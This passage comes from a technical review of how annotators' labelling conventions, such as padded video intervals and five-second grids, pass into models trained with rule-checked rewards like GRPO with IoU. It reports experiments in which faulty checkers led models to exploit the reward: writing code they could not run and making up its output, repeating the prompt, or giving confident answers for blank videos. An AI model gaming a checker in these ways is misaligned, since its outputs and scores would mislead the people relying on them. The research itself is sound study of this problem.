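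Some of these differences come from decisions that annotators cannot avoid. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but the labels depended on how hard each person looked, so they switched to asking for objects that stand out at first glance. They also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun. A shared table of definitions kept the team consistent, but a wrong definition would affect every image of the class it defined.

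Suggested labels also influence annotators. Penquitt and colleagues collected some labels with a proposed class on the screen and some without. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposal raised the probability that annotators assigned to the proposed class by an average of 16.8 percentage points. The effect was 7.0 points on Pascal VOC and absent on KITTI. A statistical correction reduced the first two effects to 7.2 and 3.2 points.

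Because relabelling is expensive, starting with the items that models get wrong is an efficient way to find errors. In Guo's study, 61 per cent of the images that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers got wrong had a wrong label, against 11.1 per cent overall. But this is a poor way to find inherited conventions, because a model that has learned a convention gives answers that match the labels, so the affected items are never selected for review.

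### Reasoning models and annotator disagreement

The ImageNet models learned directly from labels, without a rule-checked reward. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied models associated with RLVR in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They asked language models to predict how annotators had split on three tasks: detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and choosing the more helpful chatbot reply. If 60 per cent of annotators called a post hateful and the model predicted 90 per cent, its error was 0.3.

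The study covered 60 setups, which combined five model sizes, prompts with and without examples, two ways of obtaining a prediction, and three kinds of reasoning: RLHF models answering directly, RLHF models reasoning step by step, and RLVR models reasoning at length. On items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, RLVR models did better than RLHF models in only 18 per cent of 50 matched comparisons. On randomly chosen items the results were mixed, and RLVR models did better in 62 per cent of comparisons by the error measure just described.

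The result also depends on which RLHF models are used for comparison. On the high-disagreement items, the RLVR models had a larger average error than RLHF models reasoning step by step on all five datasets. But when the prompt contained no examples, they did better on four of the five than RLHF models that answered directly. Forcing the RLVR models to think for longer rarely helped.

Ni and colleagues read a sample of 40 items on which an RLVR model and an RLHF model made different predictions. In 85 per cent of cases, the RLVR model's output focused on the annotation guideline and assumed everyone would apply it the same way, while the RLHF model's output considered how people's backgrounds might differ. They suggest that training on mathematics and code, where answers are less open to dispute, may encourage that assumption.

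This is weak evidence for inheritance. A model that predicts everyone will agree has not necessarily learned any particular annotator's habit, and the study did not vary the labels used in training. It also did not isolate the effect of RLVR. Four of the five RLVR models were smaller ones that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, without reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1's own training also included rewards based on human preferences.

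A proper test would keep the training method fixed and change the reference labels. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (2026) comes closer to this by scoring the same video predictions against two sets of labels. The trained models outperformed the model they started from only on the set whose conventions they had been fitted to.

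## How training turns a convention into behaviour

Suppose a person in a video pours a drink from second 10 to second 13. The annotator marked 8 to 15, which includes reaching for the bottle and putting it down. A user who asks when the person pours the drink, and only wants to jump to the right part of the video, would accept either interval.

The model writes eight answers. Six give the interval as 10 to 13 seconds, which overlaps the 7-second reference by 3 seconds, for an IoU of 3/7, or 0.43. The other two give 8.5 to 14.5 seconds and have an IoU of 6/7, or 0.86. With a pass mark of 0.5, the tight answers get a reward of 0 and the wide ones get 1. A quarter of the answers pass, the same fraction as when the string-matching checker accepted only one of the four answers to 27 + 48. The advantages are therefore again −0.58 for each tight answer and +1.73 for each wide one.

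Using the raw IoU as the reward looks gentler, since a tight answer then earns 0.43 instead of nothing. But the advantages are exactly the same. If a group contains only two different rewards, and a share w of the answers earns the higher one, GRPO's formula reduces to:

A(higher) = √((1 − w) / w)

A(lower) = −√(w / (1 − w))

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size, so rewards of 0.99 and 1.00, in the same proportions, would also give −0.58 and +1.73.

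All eight answers satisfy the user, so the gradient (the direction in which training moves the model's weights) comes entirely from the annotator's convention. The update makes wide answers more probable. If six of the next eight are wide, each tight answer gets an advantage of −1.73. Once every answer is wide enough to pass, all the advantages are zero, and the reward does not move the model back towards 10 to 13.

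The picture changes when some answers are wrong. Suppose a wrong answer picks a different part of the video and has an IoU of 0:

| Group of eight | Reward | Tight | Wide | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tight, 2 wide | Pass mark of 0.5 | −0.58 | +1.73 | none |
| 6 tight, 2 wide | Raw IoU | −0.58 | +1.73 | none |
| 4 tight, 2 wide, 2 wrong | Pass mark of 0.5 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 tight, 2 wide, 2 wrong | Raw IoU | 0 | +1.41 | −1.41 |
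| 2 tight, 2 wide, 4 wrong | Pass mark of 0.5 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 tight, 2 wide, 4 wrong | Raw IoU | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 |

With raw IoU, a tight answer scores higher than one from the wrong part of the video, which partly protects it while such mistakes are common. Early in training, the reward mostly teaches the model to find the pouring. As the mistakes disappear, differences in where answers start and end make up more of what is left to learn. The pass mark offers no such protection here, because a tight answer and one from the wrong part of the video both score 0.

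A pass mark can also remove the pressure entirely. If the annotator had marked 9 to 14, the tight answers would have an IoU of 0.6 and the wide ones 0.83. Both would pass, so the model would learn nothing from the group, whereas raw IoU would still give advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. With a pass mark, a convention therefore has no effect until it is strong enough to make some answers fail, and then it applies at full strength.

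Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, along with an adjustment for answer length. The advantage is then the reward minus the group's mean. In the original group of six tight and two wide answers, the pass mark gives advantages of −0.25 and +0.75, and raw IoU gives −0.11 and +0.32. Both rewards still favour the wide answers, but the advantages from raw IoU are now less than half as large, and an IoU gap of 0.01 would have almost no effect. A competing pressure, such as the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, can more easily outweigh these smaller advantages.

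### Random and systematic errors

When the checker rejects a tight answer, it makes a false negative. Much of the theory about faulty rewards assumes that such errors are random. Egashira and colleagues define a random error as one whose probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the question or on some property of the answer, such as its wording or, here, its edges. A model can learn to avoid or trigger systematic errors by changing such properties, but these changes don't affect random errors.

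For random errors, one number summarizes the damage. Let f₊ be the false-positive rate and f₋ the false-negative rate. A correct answer earns 1 − f₋ on average, and a wrong one earns f₊. The difference is:

J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

Suppose the checker accepts wrong answers at rate f₊ and rejects correct ones at rate f₋, and let J = 1 − f₊ − f₋. If a share c of the answers is correct, the expected mean reward is f₊ + Jc. Subtracting that mean leaves, on average, J(1 − c) for a correct answer and −Jc for a wrong one. A perfect checker would leave 1 − c and −c, so random errors shrink the signal by a factor of J but keep its direction as long as J is positive. With f₊ at 0.1 and f₋ at 0.2, J is 0.7. When J is zero, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, and when J is negative, wrong answers earn more. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that when GRPO divides by σ, the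 standard deviation of the noisy rewards, the gap between correct and wrong answers becomes J/σ, so its sign still depends only on J.

An experiment tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems with test results flipped at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8 per cent with no flips, 18.6 per cent with J at 0.7, 13.4 per cent with J at zero, and 0.16 per cent with J at −0.1. The theory also predicts that, as long as J is positive, flips slow training without changing the final accuracy, but the runs were too short to confirm this.

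The derivation of J assumes that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection, so J does not describe a convention. In the pouring example, the checker rejects six of eight correct answers, so f₋ is 0.75. If it never accepts a wrong answer, J is 0.25, which suggests slow but sound learning. Since every answer in the group is correct, c is 1 and the predicted average advantage, J(1 − c), is zero for all of them. The actual advantages are −0.58 for the rejected answers and +1.73 for the accepted ones. Random rejections would affect tight and wide answers equally and cancel out over many groups, but under the convention the checker always rejects the tight ones.

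As the model picks up the habit, f₋ falls to zero, so J rises to 1 even though the checker stays the same. Gupta and Joshi consider the largest gap in the field to be the lack of a comparable theory for errors that depend on the answer and that a model can exploit.

### Injected errors in arithmetic

Without such a theory, the best guide is an experiment in which researchers control the errors. Egashira and colleagues, whose English-rejecting checker came up earlier, used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate any number of these and knows every answer, so the researchers could record a model's true accuracy while training it on a faulty reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for up to 500 steps, with a different fault in each run. The table gives the percentage of new sums that each model then solved at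 the first attempt:

| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects answers that contain a certain typesetting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects answers that lack that mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Also accepts numbers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
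| Also accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Also accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three kinds. In a delay, accuracy lags behind normal training but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy stalls at a lower level, and in a collapse, it falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, although in two of these runs OLMo ended well below the accuracy it reached with normal training. Systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapses.

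Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" led to different outcomes because each word came with a different way of solving the problem. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of a mostly sound calculation. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code that they could not run, then made up its output. To measure this, the researchers defined a feature's conditional advantage as the average advantage, under a perfect checker, of the answers that contain it. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the rest.

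They then chose 51 three-word phrases, each found in 5 to 15 per cent of the untrained model's answers, and trained one OLMo model per phrase with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. How often the model already used a phrase mattered most when the phrase was associated with wrong answers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of answers and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt over and over, and accuracy fell to 2 per cent. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9 per cent of answers. The model did not adopt it, and accuracy reached 89 per cent. Phrases associated with right answers spread even when they were rare at first, and accuracy stalled at around 70 per cent in the two examples the researchers describe. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python",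 so the faulty reward for that word had no effect on it.

Unlike some of these phrases, a convention does not bring mistakes with it. The closest match in the table is the pair of opposite typesetting rules, where both runs had the same sums and correct answers and differed only in the habit they rewarded. With a correct checker, the mark became the models' most common formatting pattern, but as mentioned earlier, it disappeared under the checker that rejected it. This is a small but direct demonstration that a reward can change a habit while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, so an accuracy score is a poor way to look for inheritance.

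Two further results suggest how a convention might behave. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, it accepted fewer wrong answers than when it allowed them on both sides, but the consistent direction of its errors did more harm to final accuracy, especially for OLMo. The researchers also used a perfect checker on every tenth step. In the runs that had stalled, this restored most of the lost accuracy, but the models usually kept the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. A perfect checker accepts a right answer with or without "Certainly", so it does not discourage the word.

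The researchers chose these faults by hand and applied them to every question. Real conventions vary between annotators and often depend on the input, so their effects should usually be weaker. The same faults also produced the same three outcomes in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, so the outcomes are less likely to be limited to small models.

### The objection that labels hardly matter

A well-known result seems to undercut this argument by suggesting that annotators' choices hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, with rewards that contained little or no information about the right answer. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training with correct labels added 29.1 points, while training with wrong labels added 24.1 and rewarding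 answers by coin toss added 21.4. Rewarding any answer placed in the requested box, whether or not it was correct, added 13.8.

Rewarding answers by coin flip gives every answer an average advantage of zero, so it is surprising that the model learns anything. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because that would be 1.08, but it can reach the lower one. Clipping therefore restricts decreases in a likely token's probability more than increases, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

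Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned in Python code in 65 per cent of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right far more often than the others. After training with random rewards, the share rose to 95.6 per cent. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though results varied widely between runs.

They also rewarded the model just for writing the word "python". Within 20 steps it was using code in more than 99 per cent of its answers, and its accuracy rose. A nearly identical reward ruined Egashira and colleagues' models. Their idea of conditional advantage explains the difference: code accompanied correct answers in the first case and invented outputs in the second.

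The gains mostly did not appear in other model families, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo2. They were also much smaller on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Those problems were written after the model's training data ended, and on them the rewards that did not use correct labels changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

This has led some researchers to suspect that the model had already seen the older test questions. Gupta and Joshi cite *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each problem's text, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of MATH-500, against 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that spurious rewards activate memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation*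 (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are and gives the model no useful information. Gupta and Joshi regard the mechanism as unsettled.

Zhu and Kang challenged the result for wrong labels more directly. Shao and colleagues had built those labels from the model's most common answers, keeping those that disagreed with the answer key. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of them and found that 8 were correct but had been counted as wrong because the key was incomplete or the checker missed equivalent forms.

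They then asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and compared the supposedly wrong labels with these lists, using math-verify and then GPT-5 as a judge. This identified 16.4 per cent of the labels as correct, well below the 40 per cent (8 in 20) in the first sample. The filter may therefore have missed some, but a final manual check of 100 cases found no errors by the judge. Removing the correct labels left 12,769 problems.

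Training on the remaining labels lowered accuracy far more. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition, than the same model trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the box. The drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong labels, from an average of 1.5 points when a tenth were wrong to 9.8 when all were. Human errors in the answers to database questions had a similar effect.

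The wrong labels were easy to learn. They matched mistakes that the model already tended to make, so it earned an average reward 149 per cent higher on them than on correct labels. Yang and colleagues call such labels "active".

Zhu and Kang's reply shows that labels matter for accuracy, but it doesn't overturn all of the original result. Their model trained on wrong labels still beat the untrained model on the first attempt, although it did worse when both had several attempts. They also didn't repeat the coin toss. They trained a model with random whole numbers as labels, and it scored below the untrained model. That test differs from the coin toss because almost no answer matches a random number, while a fair coin rewards half of all answers.

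The dispute is also about accuracy, whereas inheritance concerns which correct answer a model gives. Even if labels had no effect on accuracy, they could still determine whether a model marks 10 to 13 or 8 to 15. *Spurious Rewards* does show that a habit can grow without help from the labels. Random rewards don't favour Python, yet the model came to use it in almost every answer.

### Why noise correction leaves conventions in place

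Several training methods are meant to compensate for faulty rewards. Zhu and Kang tested five of them, including Dr. GRPO, with half the labels wrong. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels, and none clearly improved on ordinary GRPO with the same wrong labels. One of the five, PGFC, requires the rate of wrong labels as an input, and it failed even though the researchers supplied the true rate. However, Gupta and Joshi report that PGFC raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where false negatives depended on an answer's format.

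For a convention, the difficulty is visible in the arithmetic. If errors are random, the formula for the expected reward can be turned around to estimate the true one:

corrected reward = (observed reward − f₊) / J

In the pouring example, f₊ is 0 and J is 0.25, so each wide answer gets a corrected reward of 4 and each tight answer gets 0. The group average is 1, as it would be with a perfect checker, but the wide answers still receive all the reward. The correction uses one error rate for all correct answers, so it cannot identify which ones the checker wrongly rejected.

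Yang and colleagues replace a suspect label with the model's own most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and become more frequent during training. On mathematics problems with artificially wrong labels, this raised accuracy by 3.6 to 3.9 points on average. If a label reflected an annotator's convention, the method could replace that convention with the model's own, or confirm it if training had already made it the model's most common answer. Agreement among the model's answers cannot show which convention the user would prefer.

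### Control runs

A habit that grows during training may come from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) or from the labels, and often comes from both. In the pouring example, the base model produced the wide answers and scoring against the reference favoured them. It is useful to ask whether different labels would have produced a different habit.

Comparing the model before and after training does not settle whether a habit came from the labels, because training can narrow a model's habits even with a perfect checker. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, when several kinds of correct answer earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. A kind of answer grows if its share of the correct answers exceeds the sum of the squares of all the shares. With shares of 0.75 and 0.25, that sum is 0.625, so the more common kind grows.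 The theory treats each kind of answer as a separate option, which is only roughly true of real models. But it suggests that if the base model already favoured a habit, finding that habit after training is weak evidence that the model inherited it from the labels. The labels are a more likely cause if a model that mostly gave tight intervals switches to wide ones.

Extra training runs can separate the explanations. Each should use the same model, prompts and settings, and change only the reward. For a model whose intervals have become wider, the predictions are:

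| Reward in the extra run | If widening comes from the base model | If it comes from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | Intervals widen | No consistent widening |
| Any answer in the right format | Intervals widen | No consistent widening |
| Accepts both tight and wide answers | Intervals widen | No consistent widening |
| IoU with tight references | Intervals still widen | Intervals become tighter |

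The run with tight references is the most informative because it replaces one convention with its opposite and keeps everything else the same. Suppose answers average 3.5 seconds before training, 4 seconds after training on coin tosses, 6 seconds after training on wide references and 3 seconds after training on tight ones. The labels then account for the 3-second difference between the last two runs, while the coin-toss run shows that answers can widen somewhat without labels. The arithmetic experiment with opposite typesetting rules used the same design but studied accuracy.

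*Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and using coin-toss and similar rewards as routine controls. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, show why one family is not enough. Qwen models coped with many corrupted labels in mathematics, but lost accuracy on problems about graphs (networks of linked points) once half the labels were corrupted. Llama models lost accuracy at that level even in mathematics. Further pretraining on mathematical text made a Llama model respond to reinforcement learning more like Qwen, which suggests that much of the difference comes from what a model has already read. Testing only one model may therefore miss a label effect that is large in another.

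A simpler control, which requires no training, is to put a few worked examples in the base model's prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least outperform the base model prompted this way. The same comparison works for habits. If three examples with wide intervals make the base model's intervals as wide as the trained model's, a short prompt was enough to produce the habit, and training only made it the default.

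Coin-toss rewards need no extra labels, but the run with opposite references needs a second set. If the convention is regular, a program can generate that set. For example, it can trim two seconds from each end of the annotator's interval, so that 8 to 15 seconds becomes 10 to 13.

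## Where annotators mark the edges of video moments and image boxes

Two groups of people have re-annotated the Charades-STA test videos, so researchers can score the same predictions against references with different edges. No other dataset gives such direct evidence on whether a model trained with a rule-checked reward learns where its annotators place edges.

### Two extra seconds on each side

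Each interval in Charades-STA marked an action class before anyone attached a sentence to it. Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*, asked five annotators to mark the moments again for 1,000 of the test sentences. Xu and colleagues later rescored each annotator's interval against the benchmark's and against the median interval of the other four.

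The table gives the share of sentences for which two intervals reach an IoU of 0.5. RELAY, Xu and colleagues' own system, uses a general-purpose model that they did not train on labelled moments.

| Interval | Median length (seconds) | Matches the benchmark (%) | Matches the other annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 4.2 | 44.0 | 67.2 |
| One annotator, with 2 seconds added per side | 7.8 | 73.7 | 51.6 |
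| Benchmark | 7.1 | – | 49.7 |
| RELAY | 2.9 | 23.4 | 43.2 |
| RELAY, with 2 seconds added per side | 6.5 | 65.6 | 57.2 |

A person who marks a moment the way other people do would therefore fall below the benchmark's pass mark on 56 per cent of these sentences. Padding would explain much of this. If the reference includes two extra seconds on each side of the event, an exact answer has an IoU of 0.51 when the event lasts 4.2 seconds, the median length that people marked. An exact answer fails if the event is shorter than four seconds.

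Xu and colleagues tried widening the annotators' intervals by several margins. The share matching the benchmark was 68.4 per cent with one second added per side, 73.7 with two, 72.8 with three and 57.8 with five. The drop at five seconds suggests that the benchmark adds a fairly specific amount, because the share would not have fallen if wider intervals were simply easier to match. With two seconds added, annotators match the benchmark more often than they match one another, although this comparison slightly favours the benchmark because an error of the same size at an edge matters less in a longer interval. Still, adding two seconds per side removes most of the systematic difference, as we would expect if the difference came from a convention.

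The extra seconds might cover the whole activity around the named action. To test this, Xu and colleagues asked RELAY's model for the interval from getting ready for the action to finishing it. They used a version of Charades-STA with more detailed queries, in which the system also has to find the right video. Asking this way raised the share of correct answers from 11.8 to 14.1 per cent, while adding two seconds to each side raised it to 21.4 per cent. The model may have followed the request badly. If it followed the request well, the padding has more to do with how workers marked action classes than with the sentences.

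Some references are plainly wrong, and the margin can hide this. In one video, the sentence describes someone eating a sandwich, but the benchmark's interval covers the person drinking from a cup. The annotators all put the sandwich later. RELAY chose the drinking scene, and the margin raised its IoU with the benchmark from 0.07 to 0.54, so the wrong answer passed. Xu and colleagues found 12 sentences where RELAY passed because of the margin even though its original answer did not overlap the annotators' median interval. On 105 others, RELAY's original answer already agreed with the annotators' and needed the margin only to pass the benchmark. A checker that uses these references will reward answers that match their errors as well as their conventions.

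The same rule works poorly on ActivityNet Captions, a dataset of longer YouTube videos. Otani and colleagues' annotators re-marked 1,288 of its queries, matching the benchmark on 35.1 per cent and one another on 52.0 per cent. The benchmark's intervals are again longer, with a median of 28.2 seconds against 16.7, but adding two seconds per side raises the match only to 37.6 per cent, and adding five raises it to 37.9. Neither margin closes the gap, and the annotators disagree with one another on nearly half of the queries, so ambiguity probably explains more of the difference here than in Charades-STA.

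### How TimeLens relabelled the videos

The other relabelling comes from *TimeLens* (2025), a project on finding moments in video, and covered the datasets Charades-STA, ActivityNet Captions and QVHighlights. Annotators first checked each query without seeing the original interval, and rewrote it if it was vague, repeated another query or described something that never happened in the video. The same person then marked the interval, following a rule to exclude any part that did not fit the description. Another annotator checked every item, and the team sent back any batch with too many mistakes.

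The new version of the Charades-STA test set has 3,363 items. Annotators rewrote the queries of 2,467 and revised only the intervals of the other 896. *TimeLens* reports that 34.9 per cent of the original samples had inaccurate intervals and counts all of these as errors. Some certainly are, like the sandwich. Others are errors only if the query was not meant to include the seconds around an action, and in that case the new rule settles a question that the original annotators never faced.

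### One set of predictions, two sets of labels

*Accuracy Is Not Evidence* takes 870 test questions whose sentences are identical in both label sets, so that only the intervals differ, and scores each model's predictions against both. Three of the models, Time-R1, TimeZero and VideoChat-R1, come from other groups, which trained them with an IoU reward. All three started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a Qwen model that accepts video. TimeLens-8B started from the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The *TimeLens* team also used the IoU as the reward, after a short phase of imitation, but took the references from its own training set. The table gives R@0.5 as a percentage:

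| Model | Original labels | TimeLens labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 52.5 | 36.9 |
| Time-R1 | 61.6 | 34.0 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 71.1 | 37.8 |
| TimeZero | 71.3 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to imitate 2,400 original labels | 62.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 63.1 | 53.7 |
| TimeLens-8B | 43.2 | 62.4 |

Under the original labels, the three models trained with IoU rewards lead their starting model by 9 to 19 points. Under the TimeLens labels, the difference ranges from −2.9 to +0.9 points. TimeLens-8B, by contrast, trails its starting model by 19.9 points under the original labels and leads it by 8.7 under the new ones. Anyone who had only the original labels would conclude that training had badly damaged the model.

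Models trained with the same type of reward thus had opposite results, depending on where their reference labels came from. TimeZero and VideoChat-R1, which trained on Charades-STA's own training set, also have about twice Time-R1's lead under the original labels, but almost none of that advantage remains when the labels are changed. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the models also differ in their starting points, training videos and prompts.

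Much of the difference comes from the length of the intervals. TimeLens-8B has an R@0.5 of 0.417 on all 3,720 original test questions. When the researchers kept the centre of each prediction but set every length to 8 seconds, which is typical of the original labels, the score rose to 0.678. Giving each prediction the exact length of its reference interval instead raised the score only slightly further, to 0.685.

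TimeZero scores 0.677 on the same test, so a model that had learned a different convention could match it if given a single number about the labels. This shows that a model needs little information about a video to gain 26 points on this benchmark, though it doesn't prove that TimeZero gained its accuracy in the same way.

### The five-second grid in DiDeMo

DiDeMo, a set of personal videos from the photo site Flickr, has a convention that is easier to recognize. Its annotators chose from fixed five-second segments within the first 30 seconds of each video, so every reference starts and ends on a multiple of five seconds. At least half of the references in the test set that Xu and colleagues used are a single segment long.

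After training on such labels, VideoSearch-R1 reproduces their five-second grid. Xu and colleagues found that both endpoints of its released predictions fell on multiples of five seconds in 95.1 per cent of cases for DiDeMo, but in only 6.1 per cent for Charades-STA. RELAY, which has not learned the grid, scored 14.9 per cent on DiDeMo. Rounding its answers to the nearest segment boundaries raised that score to 41.3 per cent without changing which videos it chose.

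Some viewers arguably like the lead-in that the extra seconds in Charades-STA provide, but it is much harder to think of a viewer who wants every moment to begin on a multiple of five seconds. That grid comes from the labelling method, and the model has learned it. VideoSearch-R1's training combined imitation of the labels with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed.

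### What models learned besides the edges

*Accuracy Is Not Evidence* reports several results suggesting that IoU rewards made these models better at finding events, not just at matching annotators' conventions.

In one test, the researchers swapped the frames of an event with an equally long block from elsewhere in the video, then asked the model again. A prediction counted as following the event if its IoU with the relocated reference interval was at least 0.5. The three public models followed the event 15 to 21 points more often than their starting model. The relocated interval keeps the length of the original label, so a model that has learned the labels' usual length has some advantage. Restricting the test to questions that both models already answered correctly reduces that advantage but may not remove it.

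A stronger result comes from a model the researchers trained themselves, using an IoU reward and 2,400 examples from Charades-STA. They tested it against the TimeLens labels for QVHighlights, a dataset that was not used in this training and whose videos are about five times as long. Its R@0.5 was 12.2 points higher than the starting model's 40.7 per cent. This gain is unlikely to come from copying the padding in Charades-STA, because the test videos are different and another team marked their references under a strict rule.

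The researchers also checked whether training only taught the model where events usually occur. The single interval that best fits the training labels is the first 47 per cent of every video. The model gained 17.8 points on test questions where this interval is a poor answer and 11.0 points where it is a good one. If the model had only learned the usual position, it would have gained more on the questions where this interval is a good answer.

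These results are compatible with the lead vanishing on the 870 questions. A model can get better at finding events but worse, by the standard of the new labels, at marking their edges, and the two changes would partly cancel out. One could check this by resizing the predictions of TimeZero and the others to a length typical of the TimeLens labels and rescoring them.

Some models learned a less welcome regularity as well. When the researchers replaced every frame with black, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave an interval for 12 per cent of the Charades-STA questions, and almost none of these intervals were correct. After training, the figures were much higher:

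| Model | Gave an interval for a black video (%) | Counted as correct (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 11.6 | 0.7 |
| Trained with an IoU reward on 16 frames per video | 32.4 | 3.7 |
| Time-R1 | 79.6 | 10.5 |
| TimeZero | 96.8 | 13.6 |
| Trained to imitate 2,400 labels | 78.4 | 14.0 |

A correct answer about a black video can come only from the sentence, the video's length and what the model has learned about the labels. General knowledge helps little, since a general-purpose model that Xu and colleagues gave only the sentence and the length was correct 0.8 per cent of the time and usually chose nearly the whole video. The trained models had learned roughly where Charades-STA intervals lie and how long they last. Part of that pattern comes from the videos themselves, since people filming a 30-second scene at home may get to the action quickly. But no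 user wants a confident interval for a video that shows nothing, and the models trained to imitate labels gave such intervals as readily as those trained with a reward.

### Looking at the event and copying its edges

Black videos are an extreme case. To measure how much a model relies on the event in ordinary videos, *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* keeps the answer fixed and changes the frames. Suppose the query is "another person is fixing a doorknob" and the reference runs from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds. The researchers compute how probable the model finds that answer in the original video. They then black out the frames between those times and compute the probability again. As a control, they black out the same number of frames elsewhere in the video. The measure is:

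ψ = (fall in log-probability with the event masked) − (fall with other frames masked)

Both falls are averages over the tokens of the answer. ψ is high if the model relies on the event, and zero if the model reacts equally to any black frames, however strongly.

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a ψ of about 0.2. For the models trained with IoU rewards, ψ was between 0.08 lower and 0.05 higher, which is within the variation the researchers saw between repeated runs of one training method. So these models gave more correct answers, but their confidence in a correct answer didn't depend on the event any more than before.

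The new correct answers still depended largely on the video. Of the answers that became correct only after IoU training, 24 per cent stayed correct when the researchers masked the event, compared with 88 per cent when they masked other frames. The model may have found an event it had missed before, or put wider edges around one it had already found. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both kinds of answer would depend on the event's frames.

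The researchers then trained models to raise ψ directly. Their method rewards a larger drop in the answer's probability when the event is masked, penalizes changes when other frames are masked, and trains the model to imitate the reference interval. It raised ψ by 1.63 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. After training, masking the event cut the probability of a typical answer token to about a sixth of its unmasked value, while masking other frames barely changed it.

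A model can depend strongly on the event and still not place its edges where the event begins and ends. The researchers applied the method to TimeLens-8B, using 2,400 examples with the original Charades-STA labels. Its ψ rose by 1.36. On the 870 shared questions, its R@0.5 rose from 43.2 to 67.0 per cent under the original labels but fell from 62.4 to 42.9 per cent under the TimeLens labels. Setting its intervals to 8 seconds now raised its score on the full original test by only about two points, from 0.626 to 0.649, because it had already learned that length.

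Of all the experiments on Charades-STA, this experiment comes closest to replacing one convention with its opposite. One pass through 2,400 examples reversed which labels the model fitted. The method learns from the probability of the annotated answer instead of scoring the model's own answers. The reversal therefore shows how easily a model's edges change, but not how fast an IoU reward would change them. It also shows that relying on the event and marking it in a particular way are separate skills, because a model can rely on the right frames and still output the edges it learned from its references.

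### What training on the new labels gained

The *TimeLens* team also inspected part of the data commonly used to train such models and found even more errors than in the test sets. Relabelling it all by hand would have taken too long, so the team used multimodal models to write new queries and intervals for the same videos. The resulting set, TimeLens-100K, has about 100,000 examples.

The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the old data and on the new data, then tested both versions on the hand-made TimeLens labels. R@0.5, as a percentage, was:

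| Test set with TimeLens labels | Trained on the old data | Trained on TimeLens-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA | 30.4 | 53.9 |
| ActivityNet Captions | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| QVHighlights | 46.1 | 62.2 |

Better edges are only one possible cause of these large gains, because the new training data also has clearer queries and fewer descriptions of things that never happen. People relabelled the test sets, and models separately relabelled the training data, but the team judged both by the same written criteria. On the original Charades-STA labels, the final 7-billion-parameter TimeLens model scored 39.8 per cent, barely above the 38.2 of the model it started from.

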